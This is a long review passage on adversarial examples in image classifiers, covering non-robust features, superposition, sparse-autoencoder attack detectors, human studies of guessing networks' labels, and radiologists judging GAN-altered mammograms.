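Sharpness-aware minimisation, another training method, seems to protect mainly against bugs. It looks for weights that can change slightly without doing much harm. At a limit of 3/255, it reduced the share of attacks scoring below 0.10 from 39.6% to 16.2%, but the average perturbation needed to change the useful features stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 under adversarial training. This supports treating bugs and non-robust features as separate weaknesses. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival or complementary account, which attributes adversarial vulnerability to superposition, the subject of the next section.

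### What this means for detection

A defender could train a second network and flag any image on which the two networks disagree. Nakkiran's figures suggest that this would catch almost all bugs but miss at least 52% of ordinary PGD images, because the second network would make the same mistake. With larger perturbations, 82.5% of PGD images transferred. Several networks trained the same way might not help much if they have all learned the same non-robust features. Li and colleagues' results suggest that a network trained differently would be a better choice.

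Flipping or cropping an image and checking whether the label changes would also catch most bugs and miss most PGD images. But the logits, the scores that determine the label, can shift even when the label stays the same. The noise test of Roth and colleagues, which tracks the logits, caught nearly all PGD images on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255. Crawford and colleagues found almost no bugs in the same setting. The two papers used different networks and disturbed the images in different ways, but together they suggest that the logits can expose an attack based on useful features even when the label doesn't change.

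Detectors that measure activations have a different problem. If the perturbation adds a pattern that clean deer also have, some of the activations should look normal for a deer. The combination is still unusual, because the visible features indicate a cat. A defender could look for this conflict by checking whether an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one disagree, but the two would also disagree on many clean images. In experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, the ordinary network classified 95.25% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and the adversarially trained one 90.83%, so they must have disagreed on at least 4.4% of them. If attacks were rare, most disagreements would therefore be false alarms.

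A detector that does well against very small perturbations may therefore be catching mostly bugs, and its results may not carry over to larger perturbations. An attacker may not need a special method to avoid it, because ordinary PGD already favours useful features once the perturbation limit is large enough.

### Artefacts or knowledge that people lack

A pattern that predicts labels on new photographs is more than random noise in the training data. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Buckner argues that it might still not be a real feature of the things in the photographs. It could be an artefact, which carries useful information but is partly produced by the method used to process the data. For example, we can use a lens flare to work out where the light is coming from, but the flare's shape depends on the lens as well as the light.

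Dismissing a pattern because people can't see it would be the opposite mistake. Many animals have an extra type of colour receptor, and a bird may see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. We might need to know about those contrasts to understand how the bird chooses a mate. Non-robust features might similarly give networks knowledge that people lack, and Buckner speculates that patterns of this sort help networks predict how proteins fold. What people can perceive is also partly an empirical question, and he cites experiments in which they guessed a machine's labels for some adversarial images better than chance.

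Whether something counts as an artefact can depend on what we want to know. A lens flare is a nuisance to someone measuring the brightness of an object, but a film director may add one on purpose. Buckner suggests three ways to make progress:

- Classify non-robust features and find out which choices in a network's design produce them.
- Check whether the same features appear when researchers use very different methods on the same data.
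- Test whether the features allow people to control the thing they are studying as well as predict it.

The later experiments can be read as partial attempts at the second check, and their results are mixed. Many non-robust features reappear in networks with different starting weights or designs, so they aren't quirks of a single network. But these features are much less useful to networks trained in other ways, which makes it more likely that they are artefacts of training with labels.

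The relabelling experiment can't test whether a pattern found by a network gives people control over the thing being studied, because a perturbation changes the photograph and the network's label but not the animal itself. Buckner argues that in protein research, the test would be whether scientists could use a pattern that a network had found to make a protein fold in a chosen way.

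## Networks that store more features than they have dimensions

The relabelling experiment showed that networks can learn from patterns in a perturbation that people don't see, but it did not explain why such faint patterns change a network's scores so much. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The features then have to overlap, so an attacker can change the network's reading of one feature by making tiny changes to many others. The clearest evidence comes from small artificial networks, where researchers can control the amount of overlap.

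### How features come to overlap

Researchers often assume that each feature a layer represents, such as "fur" or "wheel", has its own direction in the layer's activation space, and that the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. A layer with 512 units has 512 dimensions, so at most 512 of these directions can be at right angles to one another. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 numbers, so some of its class directions must overlap.

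The smallest case is two features in one dimension. A network can store fur as a positive number and wheels as a negative one. Fur of strength 0.8 alone gives 0.8, and wheels of strength 0.8 alone give −0.8. To read the fur, the next layer replaces negative values with zero. This goes wrong only if both features are present, since fur of 0.8 and wheels of 0.5 give 0.3. If both features are rare, they seldom occur together, so one dimension is usually enough for both. According to a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the reading error shrinks towards zero as the features become rarer. A reading that only multiplies and adds would always miss at least half of each feature's variation.

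With many features, the reading of feature j is:

v_j · h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_j · v_i), summed over every other feature i

Here h is the activation vector, a_i is the strength of feature i and v_i is its direction, scaled to a length of 1. The product v_j · v_i is the overlap between two directions, which is zero if they are at right angles. The first term is the feature's own strength. The other terms are interference, the false signal from the other features. In clean images most features are absent, so most of these terms are zero.

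### Small changes that add up

Suppose each input number controls one feature, and an attacker can change each number by at most 0.02. The attacker wants to raise the reading for "dog", and 100 unrelated features each overlap with it by 0.05. Raising the dog feature directly adds 0.02 to the reading. Raising one of the others by 0.02 adds only 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, but all 100 together add 0.10. The total increase is 0.12, six times the effect of changing the dog feature alone. Where an overlap is negative, the attacker lowers that feature instead. Random changes of the same size to the 100 features would mostly cancel out, typically moving the reading by about 0.01.

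Goodfellow and colleagues used the same arithmetic for a weighted sum of pixels. Superposition is one possible reason that a network detecting dogs would give any weight to the other hundred features.

Training can suppress some interference by giving each reading a threshold below which it counts as zero. In a clean image, one unrelated feature with a strength of 1 causes interference of only 0.05, which a threshold of 0.1 would remove. The attack's 0.12 would exceed the threshold. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that an attacker can exploit overlaps at every layer, so that the errors accumulate.

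The example also suggests why perturbations look like noise. Someone who examined this one would find a hundred faint changes, perhaps slightly more gravel or slightly less brick, none related to dogs. The changes are connected only by how this network happens to store its features, which the picture doesn't show. Gorton and Lewis propose this explanation, but they didn't test it by identifying the features in real perturbations.

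Under the account in the previous section, a perturbation that changes the network's label from "cat" to "deer" contains patterns that also occur in clean photographs of deer. Under interference, the patterns may come from any feature whose direction overlaps with that of "deer", even if they don't occur in photographs of deer. Both accounts could apply to the same image. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that whether a feature is robust depends partly on how the network stores it. The same pattern could be useful to an attacker if its direction overlaps with those that decide the label, but harmless if the network stores it at right angles to them.

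### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

To test the idea, Stevinson and colleagues designed a task with known correct answers. Each input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, many of them zero, and each number is evidence for one class. The correct label is the class with the most total evidence. The network compresses the list into a small number m of dimensions, then computes a logit for each of k classes. If k is greater than m, the class directions must overlap. Even so, the networks labelled more than 95% of inputs correctly.

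After each attack, one can recompute the correct label by adding up the evidence again. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the network's label but not the correct one, so nobody had to judge whether two inputs looked alike.

The formula for the best attack is short. To move an input from class s to class t, with a limit on the total length of the perturbation, the attacker should change each input number i in proportion to:

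v_i · (w_t − w_s)

Here v_i is the direction in which the network stores that number, and w_s and w_t are the directions from which it reads the two classes. An example in the paper has three classes in two dimensions, which we can call cat, dog and truck. Cat has the direction (1, 0), dog has (0, 1) and truck has (0.71, −0.71). To turn a cat into a dog, the attacker should change the evidence for cat, dog and truck in the proportions −1, +1 and −1.41. The change in the evidence for truck is the largest and accounts for half of the attack's effect. If truck had the direction (0.71, 0.71) instead, the best attack would not change the evidence for it. A person who saw only the inputs could not tell why trucks mattered in one network and not in the other.

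Stevinson and colleagues compared this prediction with the perturbations that PGD found, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for perturbations in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity averaged 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random perturbations scored 0.00.

The formula and PGD would agree closely even if no features overlapped, because in a network this simple the formula is just the gradient of the gap between two logits, and PGD follows gradients. A random-search attack, which uses no gradients, reached a similarity of only 0.55 in the largest network.

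Changing the overlap gives stronger evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned to store the classes at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any size tested. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class to stay at right angles to all the others, attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class. The table shows accuracy under attacks of one fixed size as the researchers fit more classes into the network.

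| Size of the narrow layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes also makes the task harder, but this can't explain the whole drop in accuracy. The network kept 87.2% accuracy with 10 classes in five dimensions, but only 11.1% with 8 classes in two dimensions.

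### Why some attacks work on other networks

If an attack depends on how one network arranges its features, it should fail on a network that arranges them differently. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks with 7 classes in 2 dimensions from different random starting weights, and varied how often evidence for different classes occurred together.

When the evidence for each class was independent, the networks learned different arrangements of features, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When the classes occurred in pairs, 33% did. When each class tended to occur with its neighbours in a fixed circular order, almost all the networks learned the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. Features that often occur together interfere most if they overlap, so training pushes them into arrangements that avoid this.

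The arrangements could still be rotated relative to one another, but rotation leaves every overlap unchanged, and therefore the best attack too.

This gives a second explanation for transfer, in addition to Ilyas and colleagues' view that different networks learn the same useful patterns. If two networks learn the same features but arrange them differently, attacks built for one might fail on the other.

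### Image classifiers with a narrow last layer

Nobody can add up the evidence for each class in a photograph, so Stevinson and colleagues tested whether attacks on image classifiers have the structure that the overlaps predict. They mainly used vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them with attention layers. They inserted a narrow layer just before the logits. The weights that compute each logit give the direction of its class, so the overlaps are known.

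For each successful attack, they made two lists with one number per class. The first measures how much the class's direction overlaps with w_t − w_s. The second uses gradients to estimate how much the perturbation changed the class's logit. They then calculated the correlation between the lists, leaving out the original and target classes, whose values follow from the aim of the attack. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for perturbations of up to 2/255.

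| Dimensions for the 10 classes | Correlation | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

When the layer had few dimensions, attacks also changed the scores of other classes, and these changes correlated with the overlaps between features. One attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". Some correlation is expected, because activations can move in few ways in two dimensions, and any movement towards one class changes the scores of its neighbours. The low clean accuracy in the first row doesn't seem to explain the correlation, which was still 0.80 in a ResNet-50 that had the same two-dimensional layer and labelled 94.5% of clean images correctly.

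Giving every class its own dimension stopped the attacks in the artificial task, but not here. Attacks defeated about 80% of the previously correct labels with two dimensions and about 85% with ten (last column). Narrowing the layer lowered accuracy on blurred and noisy images but did not make attacks more successful, so Stevinson and colleagues argue that the vulnerability isn't a side effect of reduced capacity. But the figures also show that an image classifier can be just as vulnerable when its class directions barely overlap. Features in earlier layers may still be in superposition, or the attacks may exploit something else.

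Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but they do not claim that it is necessary. An attack uses whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, and that weakness may differ between networks.

A network can also run short of dimensions without a narrow layer. Weight decay, a standard training setting that penalises large weights, tends to confine activations to fewer directions. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay in ordinary vision transformers with 384 dimensions, the number of directions needed to capture 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the two lists rose from 0.14 to 0.79. A setting meant to improve a classifier may therefore also change how attacks on it work.

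### Evidence from a larger network

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) first linked superposition to adversarial inputs in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained small networks to compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. Without superposition, the weights that reconstruct the first feature are (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, they are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), and each ε gives an attacker another way to change the result. Vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed. More training data wouldn't necessarily help, because superposition remains the best solution to the task when features are sparse. But Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how far superposition explains adversarial inputs in practice.

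Gorton and Lewis extended these experiments to networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units. These networks don't produce labels, so the attacks increased their reconstruction error instead. Rarer features led to more superposition and greater vulnerability, except for one dip in vulnerability where the networks stored features in opposite pairs, like fur and wheels in the earlier example. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip, but a feature in such a pair overlaps with only one other, so an attacker may have less to combine.

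In a vulnerable network, a clean input activated a few features that hardly interfered with one another, while an adversarial input activated many interfering features at once. In an adversarially trained network, both kinds of input activated only a few features, and the average interference was about half that in the vulnerable network. So in these small networks, reducing superposition makes attacks less effective, and adversarial training reduces superposition.

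Nobody can yet directly vary or measure superposition in a large network, because the true features are unknown. Gorton and Lewis measured it indirectly in ResNet18, a classifier trained on ImageNet, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to encode a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of which must be zero, and then reconstruct the activations from that list. Researchers hope that each number stands for one feature, so that the list separates the mixed activations into the few features present in the image. The reconstruction should be less accurate if a layer packs in more overlapping features.

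Gorton and Lewis compared an ordinary ResNet18 with versions adversarially trained against perturbations of three sizes. The more robust networks had lower copying error when the same number of nonzero values was allowed. Gorton and Lewis conclude that adversarial training reduces superposition in real networks too, and say they can't think of another explanation. Another possible explanation is that the robust networks' activations vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to copy whether or not the features overlap. In the experiments with weight decay, fewer directions came with more interference. The ResNet18 result also can't show that reducing superposition would make the network more robust, because Gorton and Lewis changed only the robustness.

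### Looking for unusual combinations of features

Stevinson and colleagues expect that attacks exploiting interference will activate features in combinations that don't occur in natural data. A detector could look for these combinations. The Mahalanobis detector already does something similar with activations, though it doesn't separate them into features.

Whether this works could depend on which layer the detector reads. In the artificial network with 7 classes and 2 dimensions, the adversarial input contains an odd combination of evidence, but the hidden layer reduces it to two numbers. Those numbers may match those of an ordinary input of the target class, in which case no detector that reads only that layer could tell the two inputs apart.

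The simplest test for an adversarial image is to count its active features. Gorton and Lewis did this for ResNet18, using 100,000 images of each kind. In the last of the network's four main stages, their sparse autoencoder found an average of 126 active features for clean images, 351 for PGD images and 128 for images from the one-step gradient attack. Their published margins of error imply a standard deviation of about 21 for clean images. If the counts are roughly normally distributed, this test would separate PGD images from clean ones almost perfectly, but its AUROC for the one-step attack would be only about 0.53. In the first stage, where the averages were 33 for clean images and 42 for both attacks, the AUROC would be about 0.9 for each attack. These AUROCs are estimates, because Gorton and Lewis didn't build a detector. They also didn't count features in images with random noise, so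 a high count might only mean that an image is unusual.

Ordinary typos can also raise the number of active features. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (*At the Edge of Understanding*, 2026) trained a small language model on simple stories without typos. When they put a typo in every word, the count rose by nearly 30%. They also propose a score that gives more weight to rare features. If a feature is active on a share p of the training inputs, its weight is log((1 − p)/p), which is 4.6 for a feature active on 1% of inputs and zero for one active on half. The score and the autoencoder's copying error can together flag unfamiliar text. But the score weights each feature separately, so it could miss a strange combination of common features.

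The closest test with adversarial images is in *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026). VLMs are vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures. The detector, SAEgis, uses a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features. It selects the 256 that attacks activate much more than clean images do, then flags a new image if too many of them are active. When it combined three layers, it caught an average of 97.0% of attacks on the kind of images used to select the features, and 96.2% on other kinds. Its precision on those other kinds averaged 93.1% in tests where half the images were adversarial. This implies that it flagged about 7% of clean images, although the threshold was set to flag 2%. If 1 image in 1,000 were adversarial, only a little over 1% of the images it flagged would be adversarial.

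The researchers selected the features using an older attack, then tested the detector against a newer one on a set of photographs. The detector caught only 35% of attacks when it used a single layer near the language part of the model. It caught 91% with the first block of the vision part and 99% with all three layers together. None of the attacks targeted the detector.

SAEgis doesn't directly test the prediction about combinations, because it counts features already associated with attacks, regardless of which ones are active together. A simple detector that used the ordinary activations of the same three layers did about as well, except on new kinds of images, where its precision averaged 71.4%. The autoencoder's reconstruction error was nearly the same for clean and attacked images, so it wasn't useful for telling them apart.

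SAEgis needed at least 128 features to catch attacks reliably, which fits the idea that an attack is spread over many features. A reviewer trying to understand why it flagged an image would have to examine more than a hundred features, and might find that no single one explains it.

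## People asked to guess the machine's label

Two psychologists, Zhou and Firestone, showed people adversarial images and asked them to guess the labels that networks had given. People guessed better than chance in every experiment, by a margin that depended on which wrong labels they had to choose from and whether the image contained a pattern large enough to see. These results are the best evidence against an assumption behind most of the previous two sections, that people can't see what a network responds to in an adversarial image.

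### The guessing task

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, recruited 1,800 people online for eight experiments, numbered 1, 2, 3a, 3b and 4 to 7. They told participants about a machine that names what is in a picture but sometimes gives surprising answers. In all but one experiment, participants had to guess the machine's answer.

In Experiment 1, 200 people saw 48 "fooling images", abstract patterns that AlexNet labels with confidence. Nguyen and colleagues made them in 2015 with an evolutionary algorithm, which makes changes and keeps those that work, and wrote of images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Each image came with two labels, AlexNet's and one drawn at random from the labels of the other 47 images. A round golden blob, for example, might come with "bagel" and "pinwheel". People chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time, and they chose it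 more often than the random label for 45 of the 48 images.

A person could choose "bagel" over "pinwheel" just because bagels are golden. Experiment 2 therefore replaced the random label with AlexNet's second choice, which for the blob was "pretzel". Experiment 3a offered all 48 labels at once. Experiment 3b offered the same labels but asked "What is this?", and people did about as well, so the result doesn't depend on people trying to think like a machine.

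The other experiments used different kinds of image:

- Experiment 4 used eight fooling images that look like television static. Participants saw all eight, along with a label such as "robin" and five photographs of robins, and picked the image that matched.
- Experiment 5 used 100 handwritten digits that an attack had altered until a network misread them. The original digit was still legible, so people had to say which other digit the machine had seen.
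- Experiment 6 used 22 photographs with a patch of noise near one corner, covering about 2% of the pixels. One made a network label a subway train "milk can".
- Experiment 7 used 106 computer renderings of solid objects with an altered surface, such as an orange that a network labelled "power drill".

The table combines these results with the average agreement in each experiment. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) calculated these averages from Zhou and Firestone's public data.

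| Experiment | People above chance | Images above chance | Average agreement | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fooling images, random wrong label | 98% | 94% | 74.2% | 50% |
| 2: fooling images, network's second choice | 91% | 71% | 61.6% | 50% |
| 3a: fooling images, 48 labels | 88% | 79% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| 3b: the same, asked "What is this?" | 90% | 81% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| 4: static | 81% | 100% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
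| 5: altered digits | 89% | 73% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| 6: photographs with noise in a corner | 87% | 100% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 7: solid objects | 83% | 78% | 59.6% | 50% |

Unlike a reviewer of real images, participants didn't have to notice that an image was adversarial, because the instructions had already said that the machine's answers were surprising. They also didn't have to come up with a label unaided. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could easily have named the target classes without some idea of the options, but they note that a classifier also only picks the best label from a fixed list. That is a fair point about comparing people with networks, but it doesn't help a reviewer who has no list.

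### How much people agreed with the networks

The first column of percentages counts everyone who beat chance, even slightly. In Experiment 3a, random guessing gives one match in 48 on average, so a person with two matches counts as agreeing with the machine. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with exactly one match. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that blindfolded participants would score about 45% on this measure. None of the 335 people in Experiments 3a and 3b matched AlexNet on as many as half of the images.

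Average agreement shows the size of the effect better than the share of people who beat chance. With the altered digits, 89% of people beat chance, but the average person chose the machine's label for about 16 digits in 100, compared with 11 expected from guessing.

Even the 74% in Experiment 1 takes less insight than it seems to. Someone who could rule out 23 of the 47 wrong labels for each image, but had no idea which of the remaining 25 was right, would choose correctly about 74% of the time between AlexNet's label and a random one. Given all 48 labels, the same person would be right only 4% of the time. Participants were right 10% of the time with all 48 labels, so they must have had a better idea than this for some of the images.

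Dujmović and colleagues found that a few images accounted for much of the agreement. One looks like a chain-link fence. Others share a feature with the target class without depicting it, such as the repeating rectangles in the "computer keyboard" image. In Experiment 3a, people could often tell what kind of object the network had responded to, but they seldom identified the exact one. AlexNet's label was the most popular human choice for only a quarter of the images, and on average it ranked ninth. It was still among the five most popular choices for 63% of the images, where chance would give about 10%.

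### More tempting labels and different images

If people were eliminating labels that obviously didn't fit, agreement with the machine should fall when all the labels fit. Zhou and Firestone tested this by offering AlexNet's second choice as the alternative, and agreement fell from 74% to 62%. But AlexNet was usually more than 99% confident in its first choice, so its second choice may not be the one a person would find most tempting.

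Dujmović and colleagues picked, by eye, alternatives to AlexNet's labels that people might find tempting. For example, one of the 48 images contains a fluorescent orange curve, and AlexNet labels the image "volcano". They offered people "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can involve a similar shape. Across ten such images, 100 people chose AlexNet's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Another 100 people saw the same images with random alternatives and chose AlexNet's label 49.8% of the time. AlexNet had all these labels and hundreds more available when it classified the images with over 99% confidence.

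The choice of image matters as much. Nguyen and colleagues had made five fooling images for each class. For each of ten classes, such as penguin and keyboard, Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most like the class and which looked least like it. New participants then labelled either the ten best images or the ten worst. They agreed with the network far more often than chance on the best images but less often than chance on the worst, although the network was equally confident about both. If people and the network recognised these classes in the same way, people should have been able to label both sets.

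Agreement also varied with the network's training data. When people chose from ten labels, they picked the network's label for about 26% of fooling images made for ImageNet classifiers. For fooling images made for digit classifiers, they barely beat the 10% expected from guessing.

The results for static conflict. Zhou and Firestone's participants chose the matching image 29% of the time, more than twice the chance rate, and improved over the eight trials. Zhou and Firestone suggest that people might learn to read such images with practice. However, all eight images stayed on the screen throughout, so participants may also have improved by ruling out those they had already used. Many of these images also contain a small object that people can see if they look very closely. Dujmović and colleagues made their own static by starting from random pixels and running a gradient attack until a network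 was over 99% confident. They asked 200 people to pick the match from three images. People's choices were no better than chance overall, and not significantly better for any single image. The name "static" apparently covers both images that people can partly read and images that they can't.

Zhou and Firestone conjectured that adversarial images will tend to resemble their target class if the noise is visible, the attack also works on other networks, and the attacked system recognises ordinary images about as well as people do. In their last experiment, Dujmović and colleagues tested 20 images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. People chose the networks' label more often than chance when the other labels were random, which fits the conjecture, but less often than chance when the other labels were tempting. They also agreed with one another more often than with the networks,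 so people seem to share an interpretation of these images that differs from the networks' labels.

### Firestone's answer

The journal eLife published the reviews along with this critique. It names Firestone as a reviewer, and one review, evidently his, defends the original study at length. The reviewer argues that Zhou and Firestone only wanted to refute the claim that people can't recognise the images at all. Similarly, to refute the claim that a diet is totally ineffective, it is enough to show that 95% of dieters lose some weight, even if most lose very little. The reviewer therefore doesn't consider low average agreement an objection, and thinks the re-analysis confirms the result because every average in the table is above chance.

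The reviewer also objects to the new experiments. The researchers picked the labels that looked most fitting to them, then found that other people preferred those labels, which is close to circular. Similarly, anyone who looks for unreadable images will find some, but the interesting question is what an attack usually produces. The reviewer does accept that the new static images produced no agreement.

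Dujmović and colleagues reply that Nguyen and colleagues claimed only that it is possible to make unrecognisable images, and themselves noted that some were recognisable to anyone who knew the label. They add that Zhou and Firestone went beyond refuting an overstatement when they wrote of "surprisingly universal agreement" and concluded from Experiment 2 that people appreciate deeper features. In revising their own paper, Dujmović and colleagues replaced their judgement of which images were best and worst with the poll of 100 people. They also added the experiment with ten networks, basing its tempting labels on suggestions from 20 people.

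Both sides also softened their claims. Zhou and Firestone wrote in their preprint that human intuition was "a far more reliable guide" to machine errors than people had imagined, but they dropped the "far" in the journal version. Their critics titled a 2019 conference paper *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*, but in 2020 they called the agreement between humans and machines weak and variable.

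The remaining dispute is mostly about which question to ask. Zhou and Firestone are right that many fooling images contain something people can connect with the label. The circularity objection has some force if the question is whether human and machine vision are alike. It has less force for someone trying to work out why a network went wrong, because the tempting labels are the ones that person would think of first. A reviewer who sees an orange curve and has no list of labels might well think of a lamp before a volcano.

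### Perturbations that people barely notice

Most of the attacks in earlier sections change every part of a photograph slightly. In a well-known example by Goodfellow and colleagues, such a change makes a network label a panda "gibbon". Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could find the gibbon, and point out that such changes are often too small to alter any pixel on a monitor. They attribute this difficulty to the limits of human eyesight rather than to how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues disagree, because networks also fail when someone changes an object's colours or turns it to an odd angle, which people can easily see. They think networks often rely on features that people can see but ignore, as well as on non-robust features.

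A perturbation might still affect people who can't say what it shows. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this on 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They designed perturbations to fool ten networks at once, and gave each network an extra first layer that blurred the image as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 out of 255, which is noticeable but not enough to make an unhurried person call a cat a dog. Each image appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering random patterns, and participants chose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage.

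Any noise can make a brief image harder to recognise, so Elsayed and colleagues also showed images with the same perturbation flipped upside down. This keeps the amount of noise the same but removes nearly all of its effect on networks. People made more mistakes with the real perturbations than with the flipped ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) appears to report the same data, with matching numbers of participants. It gives the increase in the error rate as 4 to 9 percentage points, with a Cohen's d of 0.66, or an average difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The same perturbations fooled two networks between 57% and 89% of the time, though neither network had been used to design them.

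In another test, participants had to choose between two incorrect labels. For example, they might see an aeroplane, perturbed a little more strongly towards "dog", and have to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the target class more often than chance for all three pairs of classes, so the perturbation did more than degrade the image. The bias was significant when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

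Veerabadran and colleagues point out that part of the effect in the main comparison may come from noise covering the parts of the animal people need to see. When people could look at the cats and dogs for as long as they liked, they still made more mistakes with the real perturbation (13.5%) than with the inverted one (8.9%).

Their own experiments avoid this problem, and also the brief viewing. Participants saw two nearly identical versions of one photograph side by side, with no time limit, and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. The perturbations changed each pixel value by at most 2 to 16 out of 255, a range that includes the limit of 8 in many of the CIFAR-10 tests described earlier. The experiments differed in how the two versions had been altered:

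| Versions of the photograph | People | Bias towards the network's choice, above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One perturbed towards its true class, one away from it | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| One perturbed towards another class, one with the same perturbation mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| Each perturbed towards a different wrong class | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. If the perturbations had no effect on people, the bias would be zero. The bias appeared for all four target classes in each experiment and grew with the size of the perturbation. The effect sizes, measured by partial eta squared, were between 0.25 and 0.29, which researchers usually call large. But partial eta squared compares the average bias with how much people differ from one another, so a small bias that most people share can produce a high value.

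People in these experiments only had to say which of two pictures of an elephant looked more like a clock, so they weren't mistaken about anything. They also had two versions of the same photograph to compare, which a reviewer doesn't have.

### The overlap for different kinds of image

A rough way to compare these results is to divide the agreement above chance by the most that was possible. With two choices, chance is 50%, so 74% agreement is 24 points above chance out of a possible 50, or 48%. This adjusts for the number of choices but not for how tempting they are.

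| Kind of image | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Fooling images, one random wrong label | 48% |
| Fooling images, all 48 labels | 8% |
| Fooling images, three tempting wrong labels | 5% |
| Photographs with visible noise in a corner | 47% |
| Solid objects with an altered surface | 19% |
| Static from the evolutionary algorithm | 19% |
| Static from the gradient attack | about 0% |
| Altered digits | 6% |
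| Faint perturbations, two versions side by side | 6% to 14% |

People's guesses match the machine's labels most often when something in the image resembles the machine's label and the wrong alternative is easy to reject. The noise in the corner of a photograph, for instance, sometimes looks like a miniature version of the target class. Nobody tested those photographs with tempting wrong alternatives, so the 47% result may be as fragile as the 48% result for fooling images.

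For faint perturbations, the overlap is real but too small to help someone looking at one picture, because a person who chooses the network's way 56% of the time still chooses the other way 44% of the time. The overlap is evidence that people are at least slightly sensitive to the patterns networks use, and Veerabadran and colleagues think that people and networks respond to the same statistical regularities in natural images. None of the experiments tested whether people can tell adversarial images from ordinary ones, which is closer to the task of specialists looking for altered medical scans.

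## Medical scans judged by a detector and by radiologists

In a 2021 experiment, five radiologists tried to identify mammograms that a program had altered to change a diagnostic model's output. At first, the best radiologist caught 71% of the altered images and the worst caught 29%. In another study, simple detectors that read a classifier's hidden layers separated attacked medical images from clean ones almost perfectly. The two studies used different images and different kinds of alteration, so their results can't be compared directly and don't show that detectors outperform radiologists.

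### Adding and removing cancer

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) used 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women, 366 of whom had breast cancer. They trained a network to distinguish images with cancer from images without it. They also trained two generators, one to add cancerous tissue to healthy images and one to remove it from images with cancer. Each was part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which the generator is trained against a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish the generator's output from real mammograms. A penalty for departing from the original image kept the changes small.

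The diagnostic model correctly classified 44 of 74 real test images with cancer and 319 of 364 without. It misclassified the altered versions of 251 (69.1%) of the 363 images it had classified correctly. Removing cancer from an image changed the model's answer in 42 of 44 cases, and adding cancer changed it in 209 of 319.

Most of the perturbations in earlier sections leave a picture looking the same to a person. The generators in this section change the part that matters for the diagnosis. If a generator removes a tumour convincingly, the model's diagnosis of the patient is wrong, but it may fit the altered image, and a radiologist might give the same diagnosis.

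### Five radiologists look for altered images

All five readers specialised in breast imaging. They said whether each image was real or not, or that they were unsure, but didn't make a diagnosis. After two sessions with real images only, they judged 436 images, half of them altered.

For instruction, each reader next studied 100 examples, which showed a real mammogram, its altered version and the difference between the two side by side, without any explanation. The readers then judged 440 new images, again half of them altered.

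| Reader's experience | Altered images caught, before instruction | Altered images caught, after | Real images not recognised as real, before | Real images not recognised as real, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 6% | 15% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 35% | 51% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 0% | 3% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 6% | 5% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 39% | 35% |

The last two columns are 100% minus each reader's accuracy on real images. They may include some "unsure" answers, but no reader gave that answer for more than 6% of the images.

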